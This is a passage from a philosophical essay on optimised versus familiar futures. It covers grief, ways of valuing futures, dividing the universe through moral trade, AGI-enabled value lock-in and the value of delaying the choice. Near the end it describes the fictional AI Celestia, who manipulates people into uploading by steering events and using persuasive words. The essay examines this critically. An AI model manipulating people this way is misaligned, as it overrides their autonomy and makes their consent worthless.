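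Removing the occasions for grief is very different from removing the capacity for it. Moller quotes Harry Frankfurt's remark that someone who cares about a thing "makes himself vulnerable to losses." If love requires that vulnerability, it requires only that the lover would grieve if she lost the beloved. This can be true of a couple who never lose each other, just as a person can be brave without ever facing danger. Moller's point about importance also depends on what would happen if someone were gone, so people can matter to one another without anyone dying.

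The Super-resilient are a challenge to Frankfurt, since they make great sacrifices for their spouses without being liable to grief. It would be too strong to say that they love no one, but their love lacks something once the beloved can no longer respond, and many people would not want a spouse to love them like that. To such people, the capacity for grief seems well worth keeping, and they would suffer much less from it in a world where they rarely had to grieve.

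### How much pain a good life needs

*Serious Stories* considers a broader argument for keeping some suffering. Writing manuals teach that stories need pain, and Yudkowsky quotes one that says every scene must end in disaster. On this argument, a world without pain would have no stories worth reading, and people would not want to live in a world they would not want to read about, so a good life must include a little pain.

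Yudkowsky himself sees the weakness in this. Good stories and good lives meet different standards, and hardly anyone feels that a week was emptier because nobody tried to kill them. Perhaps stories need striving more than they need pain. Tragedies may also be more gripping because pain is stronger than pleasure. He cites the experimental finding that losing something hurts between 2 and 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases, and thinks the gap between torture and the best pleasures is far wider. If so, the greatness of tragedies reflects a limit on human pleasure, which designers might raise.

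Another argument is that people can enjoy good things only by contrast with bad ones. George Orwell thought this was why writers can convincingly portray a poor family as happy over a roast goose but can't do the same for the inhabitants of a perfect world. If contrast were essential, removing the worst pains would only make smaller ones unbearable. Yudkowsky replies that some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and he has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. They have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but like Pearce he guesses that something less horrible than pain could give the same warning.

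He thinks Pearce is probably right that suffering could end completely. He doubts that the present amount of suffering happens to be the best one, much as Bostrom and Ord doubt this about our present level of intelligence. He is attracted to a middle course that he calls "the path of courage". People would get rid of torture, starvation and the kind of pain that wears down the mind, and would make themselves stronger, so that the remaining pain was less frightening. They could still suffer broken legs and heartbreak without being overwhelmed. On this path, Ruth would grieve for Alan but would not develop prolonged grief disorder.

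The path of courage matches what the arguments about grief can support. If some pain is the fitting response to losing a person, that is a reason to keep the pain when someone has died, but no reason to keep toothache or to arrange losses so that people have something to be sad about. Even in the case of grief, Ruth may weigh that reason against her exhaustion, and it doesn't entitle anyone to withhold the drug.

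Yudkowsky distrusts his preference for the path of courage. He may favour it because it is the smaller change, or because he is afraid of a world without pain. A child who grew up after the end of cancer and slavery would not feel that people had already changed enough. She might go on to abolish the pain of being left by a lover, and Yudkowsky doesn't know whether she would be wrong. Mill would advise asking someone who had lived both ways. But if emotions help people see what they have lost, someone who can no longer grieve is badly placed to judge what she has lost as a result. A woman whose husband has just died may also be too distressed to judge what she would gain from being unable to grieve.

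## What a familiar future gives up, and whether the future can be divided

Suppose Ruth keeps her capacity for grief, Teresa keeps her choir, and everyone who wants a life like theirs can have one without cancer or poverty. That future might be the best one for them and still be a poor use of the universe, since what is good for particular people isn't necessarily what makes a world best. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say they think a future like this may well contain very little of the value that humanity could achieve.

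A defender of the familiar life could reply that the value it gives up doesn't matter, or could ask for one part of the universe and leave the rest to people with stranger aims.

### Measuring a future with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill give human extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles. If a guaranteed future *F* is exactly as good as a gamble that leads to the best feasible future with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise, *F* is worth *p*. A "eutopia" is worth at least 0.9, and a "mostly great" future at least 0.5.

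Their main example is a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Teresa could live there much as she does now.

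If this world is worth less than 0.5, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction, but hardly anyone would. Moorhouse and MacAskill see the appeal of refusing the gamble but think the intuition behind it is probably mistaken.

Some of the intuition may come from the belief, which many people hold, that it would be wrong to gamble with the lives of Teresa's children, however good the prize. They could refuse the gamble for that reason alone. But the scale concerns only which prospect is better, and someone can rank prospects without believing that people may always bring about the best one. A fairer test is to imagine that nobody is choosing and ask which prospect one would hope was coming. I suspect most people would still hope for the common-sense utopia.

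### Why the answer depends on scale

On an unbounded linear view, twice as many equally good lives are always twice as valuable. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people living mostly around one star, would achieve far less. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give it 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, which looks too high given the calculation above.

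Bounded views put an upper limit on value, so extra good lives add less and less. One formula that fits the score of 0.8 is

*v*(*n*) = 1 − 0.2ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of common-sense utopias. One is worth 0.8, two are worth 0.96 and three are worth 0.992. After that, it hardly matters what people do with the other galaxies.

Bounded views have problems of their own. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the total probably includes value from a vast number of alien civilisations, and humanity can move it only a tiny distance along the curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so the view becomes linear in practice.

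To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. We then need to know how goods and bads combine. Suppose people fill the universe with good lives, except for one star system whose misery is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If we apply the formula to goods and bads separately, the goods are worth 1 and the bads −0.8, so the universe is worth 0.2. If we subtract the bads before applying the formula, the total stays very close to 1, which seems more reasonable. But then a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out a million equally intense galaxies of misery, and adding a single common-sense utopia would raise the total from 0 to 0.8. It is strange that such a small addition could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

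Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only this last type of view makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and that such views are not very plausible. Their argument is good evidence that few simple formulas give the common-sense utopia a high score. It is weaker evidence that the score should be low, because the linear view also has results that are hard to accept. For example, on that view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

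Someone who is unsure which view is right might average the values they assign. With one-third confidence in the linear view and two-thirds in bounded ones, the common-sense utopia scores slightly above a half. This method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

The views can lead to sharply different policy choices. A cautious plan might have a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction, while an ambitious plan might have a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If eutopia counts as 1 and dystopia as −1, the cautious plan scores 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6 on the linear view. On a view with limits in both directions, they score 0.77 and 0.6. Which plan is better overall depends on how much influence each view gets,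 and there is no agreed way to decide that.

Most of what the familiar future loses on the linear view comes from its size, and size is not an objection to familiar lives. A future's value on that view is roughly

(share of resources used) × (value per unit of resource, compared with the best use).

Settling every galaxy with people living familiar lives would bring the first number close to 1. The second number would still be far below 1 if other minds turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. If familiar lives are a thousandth as efficient as the best alternative, a universe full of them is worth 0.001.

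Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that the best human experiences vary a lot, but it doesn't show what resources it would take to produce them. Familiar lives are probably a very inefficient use of resources for a hedonist, but they might be close to the best use for someone who thinks value depends on human friendship and history.

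Describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best one can also make it sound worse than it would be. Moorhouse warns against picturing a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future as barren, since all its joy and discovery would be real. If the best feasible future were as valuable as 10³⁰ happy human lives, that world would be as valuable as 10²⁵ such lives, while only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

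### How one flaw could spoil the rest

A future could have a large, contented population and still contain a serious moral mistake. Its people might own digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or create billions of nearly identical lives when variety matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people in history lived amid great wrongs that often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims, so inhabitants' contentment is weak evidence that a future is good.

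Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of many factors. Suppose we score ten features, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, from 0 to 1. If each scores 0.5, the average is 0.5, but the product is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1% of the maximum. Even if each scores 0.9, the product is only about 35% of the maximum. In their own illustration, the factors are independent and take random values between 0 and 1, and with five factors the expected value is about 3% of the maximum.

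Ten scores of one half leave about 0.1% of the possible value if the factors multiply, but 50% if they add. The case for multiplying is that some goods seem to depend on others. For example, making a civilisation larger adds little value if its minds feel nothing. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain, and say that her well-being might be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. If the factors multiplied, a bad enough score for pain would leave her with almost nothing. Her case suggests something between adding and multiplying.

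The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below zero. People could, for example, spread suffering wild animals to other planets or punish wrongdoers cruelly for centuries. Letting average welfare be negative and multiplying it by population size makes more sense than simply allowing negative factors, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so two disasters would cancel out. A larger future is then worse if its average welfare is below zero, which is one reason to prefer a small familiar world to a vast experiment that could go wrong.

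None of this favours the optimised life in particular. A familiar future might score badly on bliss, and hedonium would score close to 0 on friendship and variety. If no single kind of future does well on every plausible view, the question is whether the universe could be divided among futures that suit different views.

### Moral trade

*Convergence and Compromise*, a sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, discusses this possibility. Both were published by Forethought, a research organisation. The sequel gives an example of moral trade, an exchange that people make because each side thinks it improves the world. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

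The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, the smaller group could have every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, they might create minds that have a great deal of both. This is harder when each group's values are linear in resources and it wants one very particular thing, because a compromise mind would probably have little value to either. Similar views can also be hard to reconcile. Two groups that want the universe devoted to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

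### Stratified utopia

Cleo Nardo's essay *Stratified Utopia* (October 2025) works out such a division in more detail. Nardo contrasts mundane values, such as parties and raising children, with exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values are mostly about things close to home, and a limited amount of those things is enough to satisfy them. Exotic values are scope-sensitive, meaning that their satisfaction keeps rising with the amount of resources, and the place and time of those resources matter little. Earth and its surroundings could therefore serve mundane values, while the distant galaxies serve exotic ones. Nardo describes ten levels, which become stranger with distance from Earth.

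| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Today's world without atrocities such as extreme poverty and factory farming |
| 1 | Better institutions and wiser collective decisions |
| 2 | Lives that last for centuries |
| 3 | Material abundance |
| 4 | Biological bodies that people can redesign |
| 5 | Mechanical bodies as well |
| 6 | Simulated worlds whose inhabitants still think like humans |
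| 7 | Non-human minds that pursue things humans value, such as discovery |
| 8 | Optimised welfare, in vast numbers of small minds or one enormous mind |
| 9 | Whatever matter best satisfies idealised values, perhaps with no minds at all |

Teresa lives at roughly Level 0 and will be at Level 2 if she takes up the cello at 150. Hedonium is at Level 9.

Nardo thinks something like this has about a 5% chance of happening. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of four premises:

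1. Resources go to the values that care about them most (75%).
2. When people divide the universe, mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50%).
3. At that time, the two still want different resources (45%).
4. The division then persists (30%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 5%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive, and it is correct only if each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true. When a reader complained that the essay had started from an attractive future and then looked for arguments for it, Nardo agreed. A future can still be worth aiming for at a probability of 5%. Whether a division could last is part of the question of value lock-in, but the third premise also needs a closer look here.

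The division is meant to separate people who want a little nearby from people who want a lot anywhere, not familiar lives from strange ones. Someone might want a mechanical body and a house in Leeds, while someone else might want a trillion galaxies full of ordinary families. When a reader asked whether people who wanted to live for ever would have to leave Earth, Nardo replied that they might not, provided the neighbours didn't mind. The levels are therefore best read as an example of what people might agree to, and real boundaries would depend on what people wanted.

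### A worked bargain

Let *x* be the exotic side's share of nearby resources and *y* its share of distant ones. In Nardo's example, the two sides have these utilities:

Familiar: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Exotic: *x* + 100*y*

Each side cares a hundred times more about one kind of resource than about the other. If they split everything equally, *x* and *y* are both 0.5, and each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the familiar side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. In Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, the outcome is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here that outcome is the complete division, which gives each side 49.5 more than the equal split.

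The result depends on the familiar side caring little about distant galaxies. Suppose its weight on them rises from 1 to 100, making its utility 100(1 − *x*) + 100(1 − *y*). An equal split now gives the familiar side 100 and the exotic side 50.5. The familiar side still takes everything nearby, so *x* = 0. The gains over an equal split are then 100 − 100*y* for the familiar side and 100*y* − 50.5 for the exotic side. Their product is greatest when they are equal, at *y* = 0.7525.

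The familiar side therefore keeps all the nearby resources and about a quarter of the distant ones. Each side still gains 24.75 from trading, half as much as before. The exotic side ends up with about 75% of the most it could have, and the familiar side with about 62%. In Nardo's example, both got 99%.

Familiar values could well change in this way. Forethought points out that self-interest can be linear too. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want galaxies as collector's items, or want more galaxies than a rival has. Nardo replies that people compete for status more with expensive things than with large ones, and that a plot near Earth would be worth much more than a distant galaxy. That seems plausible for status, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to live longer or have more descendants.

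Bargaining power also matters. Suppose the exotic side starts with 99% of everything. By the same method, it gives up about half of the nearby resources to get the few distant galaxies it lacks, leaving the familiar side with about 51% of everything nearby. The familiar side does this well from a 1% start because the exotic side values nearby resources so little. But the calculation assumes that the stronger side respects the weaker side's starting share, when a side that could simply take the rest would have no need to bargain.

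Nardo also worries that it isn't nice for one set of values to take 99% of the stars. This doesn't trouble me much if the other side truly doesn't want them. It would be a real complaint if people had agreed to give up the stars before they understood what they might do with them.

### Losses that a division can't prevent

Nardo thinks a good division satisfies the nothing-to-mourn principle, which holds that nobody who imagines the best future should mourn the loss of anything. Turning Earth into hedonium would violate this principle. So would devoting the first million years to familiar values and all later time to exotic ones, because somebody's descendants would eventually have to make way for the exotic future.

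Taken literally, the principle is too demanding. Ruth will mourn Alan in any future, and Job could be glad of his second family and still mourn the first. The principle works better as a rule that dividing the future should not destroy what somebody loves in order to give it to somebody else.

Even this weaker rule fails where two groups love the same place. Some believers would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. If each side puts a weight of 100 on the same site, and one side's share is *s*, their utilities are 100*s* and 100(1 − *s*). These add up to 100, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Offering distant galaxies as compensation doesn't help if neither side wants them.

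A perfect copy of Jerusalem on another planet would satisfy a tourist but not someone who cares about that particular ground, just as a copy of Alan would not satisfy Ruth if she loved a particular man. Another proposal is to give a place to whoever would give up the largest share of the universe for it. This is a decent way to decide who stays on Earth if most people would happily move to a new planet with more room. For Jerusalem, it would reward whichever group had more to give up or was less willing to compromise. The two groups could share the site or take turns, as people do with contested places now, but somebody would still have a loss to mourn.

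### Objections to what strangers do

Dividing the future works best when people care mainly about what happens near them, as they often do. According to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, the universe is big and people's non-moral preferences tend to concern their own lives, not how matter is arranged everywhere. Moral preferences are less local, since someone who thinks it wrong to torture animals also thinks it wrong in another galaxy.

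One of Nardo's readers imagined two people, one who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who sees life under constant AI management as torture for everyone involved. Each would find the other's utopia worse than nothing. Nardo answered that people who worry most about wild-animal suffering usually care about its total amount, so they would mainly want a say over the distant galaxies, where most of it could occur. That resolves some of the conflict, but it doesn't help with someone who can't accept any animal suffering on Earth. Nardo has no good answer to such cases, though they seem to be rare.

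The second bargain above also applies to people who object to distant events. A villager who thinks hedonium is a desecration has no use for a distant galaxy, but she doesn't want the exotic side to have it. Because of her objection, her side could get a quarter of the distant universe and might leave it empty. Both sides would do better with a narrower agreement. If her real objection is to suffering, the exotic side could promise to create none and keep the galaxies.

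Many people might each care a little about such a promise. Suppose ten million villagers would each give up one unit of wealth to prevent cruelty in a distant galaxy, which costs a million units. Together they would give ten times the cost, but no villager can afford it alone, and each has a reason to let the others pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that people could gain a lot by paying for such things together. Dividing the future therefore requires some shared institutions as well as boundaries.

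I think objections to cruelty deserve much more weight than objections to strangeness. An animal suffering in another galaxy has grounds for complaint regardless of who else is upset. Blissful minds that dislike nothing about their lives have no such grounds, and the villager's distaste for them is a poor reason to keep them from existing. People who value human dignity everywhere may disagree, because they think such lives lack something valuable even if nobody minds.

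Caring about distant events also makes a person vulnerable to threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her resources. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if people carry out such threats, the future could lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. It also raises the possibility that a majority bans the highest goods, as most rich countries now ban psychedelic drugs. People who prefer a familiar future could impose such a ban without realising they had given anything up.

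### A right to normalcy

Some people who expect to want an ordinary life have proposed a "right to normalcy", a moral but not necessarily legal right to go on living in a biological body on Earth in physical reality. Under this right, it would be wrong to kill them for their atoms even if a computer near a distant black hole later ran happy copies of them. The usual comparison is with North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, whose inhabitants resist contact with outsiders. On this view, nobody should airdrop smartphones to them.

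This is very plausible as a right against interference. Teresa may keep her body and her bus route for the same reason that nobody may put her in an experience machine. It is much harder to say what the right covers beyond that. Nobody has to use a smartphone, and an islander could leave one on the beach. But if half the island starts using them, the others can no longer live as they did, even though nobody has interfered with them. To protect them from this, the right would have to limit what their neighbours may do.

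"Normal" is also an unstable standard. Economic growth of 2% a year has been normal for a long time, but two centuries of it would make an economy about fifty times larger. People would have to choose between preserving the normal rate of change and preserving the normal way of life. The members of a community, like those of the village in the Yorkshire Dales, have reason to preserve what they love about it and may ask outsiders not to flood it with temptations, but they can't make anyone stay.

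### Children and firewalls

Suppose a girl called Maya is born at Level 0, in a Leeds that her grandparents chose, and can expect to live about eighty years. People at Level 2 live for centuries. Dividing the galaxies can satisfy 99% of familiar values and 99% of exotic ones while Maya gets only the life available where she was born.

Nardo's plan makes her position worse, because it includes firewalls that stop information about higher levels from reaching lower ones. The firewalls let each level keep its own character, so that ordinary life doesn't turn into science fiction. They help people go on caring about ordinary things, which might look trivial beside galaxy-sized projects. They also protect people at lower levels from outside minds that might win them over with arguments or offers.

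The last of these is a good reason for some protection. A clever enough outside mind could perhaps talk Maya into anything, and her agreement would then be poor evidence that she had chosen well. But a ban on persuasion is much narrower than a ban on information, and would still let her read a plain description of Level 2. The argument from meaning is less convincing, since people in Leeds still go to choir practice even though they know that billionaires own yachts.

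Nardo accepts that it seems unjust to give people worse lives for the sake of tradition, and suggests moving them to a higher level when they die, if they would approve on reflection. Someone who believes that death should be final would stay dead. Maya might then have a heart attack at seventy-nine and wake up with centuries ahead of her. That would be far better for her than dying, but she would still have spent her last years before the heart attack with arthritis that a doctor elsewhere could have cured. Her children would grieve for someone who was alive and well, much like Teresa in her simulation, except that Teresa had agreed to be deceived.

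The plan also assumes there is a fact about what Maya would approve of on reflection, but the answer may depend on her age. A newborn has no attachment to Leeds, so almost any way of working out her idealised values would favour a longer and healthier life. If the decision rests on her values at birth, every baby should leave at once and the community will end within a generation. At seventy-nine, she has a lifetime's attachments and may share her neighbours' belief that death gives life its shape. Relying on her values at that age would mean that the people who raised her had largely decided the answer.

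Nardo also suggests copying people during their lives and sending the copies to a higher level while the originals stay. This gives somebody a good life, but the Maya who remains in Leeds gets nothing from it. She still has arthritis and doesn't know her copy exists.

Like a child born in a simulation, Maya should learn the truth when she grows up. She should also be free to leave, visit and come back. Nozick described a similar utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people are free to form and leave communities. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits that proposal with advanced AI in mind. The freedom to leave is worth little to someone who has never heard of anywhere else, so a community that keeps its firewall can't really offer it.

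Opening the firewall might empty Level 0. A mother might find that she couldn't explain to her daughter why they would both die at eighty when the people next door would not. She could move to Level 2 and take nearly everything she loves with her, including her family, her work and her choir. If most people did that, it would suggest that a short lifespan was never part of what they valued about an ordinary life. Those who stayed would at least know what they were turning down, though their children would have to wait some years to choose for themselves.

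## What value lock-in would mean for the choice

Maya can leave Leeds when she grows up only if whoever controls the exit still allows it. Nardo estimated a 30% chance that a division of the universe would last, and a promise to let children leave can last only as long as the institutions behind it. Making the arrangement permanent would solve that problem, but it would also make any mistakes by its designers permanent.

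Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can realistically change it. If people could reconsider the choice between optimised and familiar lives every century, a bad choice might do harm for a century, but under lock-in it could do harm for the rest of the future.

### How values could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically feasible, because it could perfectly preserve a detailed description of someone's values and support institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) adopts the same definition of lock-in. An event locks in a feature of the world if people could not have predicted the feature's long-run outcome beforehand and far fewer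 outcomes remain likely afterwards. Society can still change after lock-in, but within a narrower range.

MacAskill argues that values could become locked in even though nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. He compares history to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable until it settles. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes, but new technology might remove each of these limits.

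Suppose a world government wants to keep Teresa's way of life for ever, and writes a constitution that bans new senses and new emotions. It could then:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
2. put that AGI in charge of the police and army, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all;
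4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs now doing the work still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Rival countries could similarly bind themselves through a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's machines.

The whole scheme depends on the first step, since the copies would preserve any mistake in the AGI's goals. The original AGI might also be a poor guide to cases that its makers never imagined. If the constitution protects "human life", the AGI has to decide whether that includes a woman who can sense magnetic fields. These problems make the founders less likely to get what they wanted, without making lock-in itself less likely. The evidence for lock-in is entirely theoretical, since nobody has built such an institution. Karnofsky, in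 *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, admitted that his case had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel co-wrote, argues the case much more fully.

Durable copies of a person could also preserve values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would not age, so the regime would not need a successor. They might still quarrel, since each would want to be in charge. Immortality alone also does little to keep a person's values from changing, since a dictator, like Teresa, could lose nearly all his psychological links over 10,000 years.

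People who could edit their own minds might prevent that drift. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would move him, or could install a wish to obey his teacher and a wish to keep that wish. This matters for the far future only if such people hold power for a very long time. Designing the next generation would have a wider effect, because it could make a whole population endorse its rulers, who would then not need to watch it. Even without a dictator, parents who chose their children's values might end one source of moral progress, children growing up to disagree with their parents. Parents could also choose open-minded children, but every generation would have to make that choice again.

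Settling space could make the distribution of power permanent. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy still reachable. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches one first could keep it indefinitely. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

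Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until somebody found a way round them. The division of space would last only if defence still had the advantage once technology stopped improving, which is possible but hard to know now. Owners could also sell or give away their stars, or change their minds about how to use them, so secure ownership locks in who controls the stars more firmly than how they are used.

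A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. After ten rounds they would have ruled for 10,230 years. Whether they could rule for ever depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every round, they have a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds and will almost certainly fall eventually. If it halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never falling.

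A sceptic therefore only needs to show that the risk of a regime ending stops falling. Even if that risk levelled off at one in a million per year, the regime would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. On the other hand, once technology is mature, no new inventions would upset the regime, and the regime's advisers would be far better at foreseeing trouble. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to plan for. That seems reasonable, since a lock-in of even a few thousand years would be longer than any government has lasted.

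### Two permanent mistakes

Locking in a familiar future would be a mistake if something far better was possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. It would also be a mistake to lock in an optimised future that lacked what mattered, as hedonium would if hedonism is false.

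How these mistakes compare depends on whether value has an upper limit. Under the bounded formula that gives a common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, wrongly locking in a familiar future loses a fifth of the possible value, while wrongly locking in hedonium could lose all of it. Under the linear view, a familiar future that stays near one star has almost no value compared with the best possible future, so the two mistakes are about equally bad.

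They also differ in whether anybody could notice them. One commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) describes a schoolboy who thinks he wants to be a doctor because his parents would be proud. He trains for ten years, then finds out in his first month on the job that he hates it. The commenter then imagines somebody who is sure that he values happiness and sends out probes that turn the universe into hedonium. He can't discover his mistake because the probes have converted his own body as well.

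People in a familiar future could at least suspect that they were missing something, although most would probably be too contented to ask. If people must risk choosing the wrong future, this is a good reason to risk wrongly choosing the familiar one. But the reason is much weaker if the familiar future is locked in, because anyone who suspected the truth could do nothing about it.

### Does a familiar life keep options open?

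Defenders of the familiar life can reply that it need not be permanent. A village in the Yorkshire Dales could vote in a thousand years to become hedonium, but after that it could never choose to change back. On this argument, even someone who expects to prefer the optimised life should start with the familiar one.

However, people who love a way of life have a motive to preserve it, and they can enforce that preservation for ever. The commenter who imagined the hedonium probes also half-seriously suggests tying the future to the values of humanity in 2026. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone later wanted something that people now would hate, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over, but admits that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to lock in the obedience of wives.

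A familiar life with centuries of good health could also be less open than life today. Death has always removed powerful people eventually. If Teresa's boss, her member of parliament and the owner of her newspaper all stay healthy for 600 years, her grandchildren may wait a long time for anyone new to take charge. Term limits would help replace the politician, but probably not the newspaper's owner.

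A familiar life keeps options open only while the people living it can still question it, learn about alternatives and leave. A society of posthumans who made small, reversible changes could also keep options open, and might do better if its members found it easier to compare different lives.

The second objection is that keeping options open takes time, and lives and resources are lost during the delay. At the current death rate, about 60 billion people would die during a thousand-year wait for a cure for ageing. But people could postpone a decision about hedonium without postponing medicine. Someone replying to Hanson's criticism of long reflection suggested aiming first for lives of 10,000 years, and using that time to decide whether to live for a million. This would save most of the lives, but it would also keep today's powerful people alive while everyone decided.

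Waiting loses resources because stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Dai in the same discussion, says he has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before it lost an appreciable fraction of the future. On a linear view, even a tiny fraction is an enormous number of lives, but by the same reasoning a small improvement in how everything else is used should be worth more than the loss. A greater danger is that something goes badly wrong during the wait.

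### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the choice between an optimised and a familiar future is permanent. The optimised future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and the familiar one is certain to be worth 10. Committing to the optimised future now has an expected value of 50, so it beats the familiar one.

People could also wait until they know which value is correct. Half the time they would learn that the optimised future is worth 100 and choose it. Otherwise they would choose the familiar future and get 10, so the average is 55. If waiting carries a probability *r* of a worthless outcome, such as extinction, its expected value is 55(1 − *r*). This is more than 50 only if *r* is below about 9%.

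If the familiar future is worth 60, it becomes the better choice now. Waiting then has an expected value of 80(1 − *r*), which is more than 60 only if *r* is below 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show how the limit changes:

| Value of the familiar future | Best expected value now | Value of waiting if nothing goes wrong | Wait if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 55 | 9% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 33% |
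| 60 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 90 | 90 | 95 | 5% |

People should accept the most risk in order to wait and learn more when the two futures look equally good. Someone who thinks a familiar future is worth almost nothing has little reason to wait, since she would gamble on the optimised future anyway. Someone who thinks it is nearly perfect also has little to learn by waiting.

The calculation understates the value of waiting in one respect, because there are several optimised futures to choose from. Suppose people must choose between tiny blissful minds and enormous minds with thousands of friends, and know only that one is worth 100 and the other 0. Committing now has an expected value of 50 and waiting has an expected value of 100(1 − *r*), so waiting is better if the risk *r* is below 50%. Even someone sure that the best future is an alien one should therefore want to know which alien future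 it is before committing.

The calculation also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose instead that reflection gives the right answer only 80% of the time. If it comes out against the optimised future, that future still has a 20% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 20. That is better than a familiar future worth 10, so people would choose the optimised future whatever the answer, and waiting would be pointless. With a familiar future worth 60, waiting would still help, but only if *r* was below about 14%. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how often reflection gives the right answer.

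### Changes that win their own approval

People might also reflect badly because somebody is steering them. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, an online story based on *My Little Pony*, an AI called Celestia sets out to satisfy people's values inside a simulation where everyone is a pony. She does not let herself edit a person's mind directly, but she understands people well enough to find the words and events that will persuade them to upload. She also makes life outside worse for many who hesitate, and eventually almost nobody is left on Earth.

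If Celestia came to Leeds, Teresa would refuse to upload at first. Then her bus route might close and her sister might upload, and every evening a friendly voice would say exactly the right things to her. After a year she would agree, and later she would be glad she had. Her consent and her later approval would be weak evidence that she chose well, because both would come from the same process, and Celestia could produce them whatever the simulation was like.

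One test of Celestia's methods is whether Teresa would have accepted them if someone had described them to her beforehand. She would surely have objected to losing her bus route. This test is too strict to use alone, since many slave owners would have refused in advance to hear any argument that might change their minds about slavery. A second test is whether the same methods could lead people to a bad conclusion just as easily. If the simulation were horrible, an honest description would put people off, but Celestia's methods would still fill it.

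A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a similar point with arithmetic. Someone looking for the prime factors of an enormous number is told a new divisor and confirms it by dividing. Then a hypnotist convinces him that the answer is 2 × 2. Both experiences feel like learning something. Another commenter objects that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, while a person's values may partly depend on how she reflects. This is fair, but even someone who thinks people create their own values can refuse to let a hypnotist create them.

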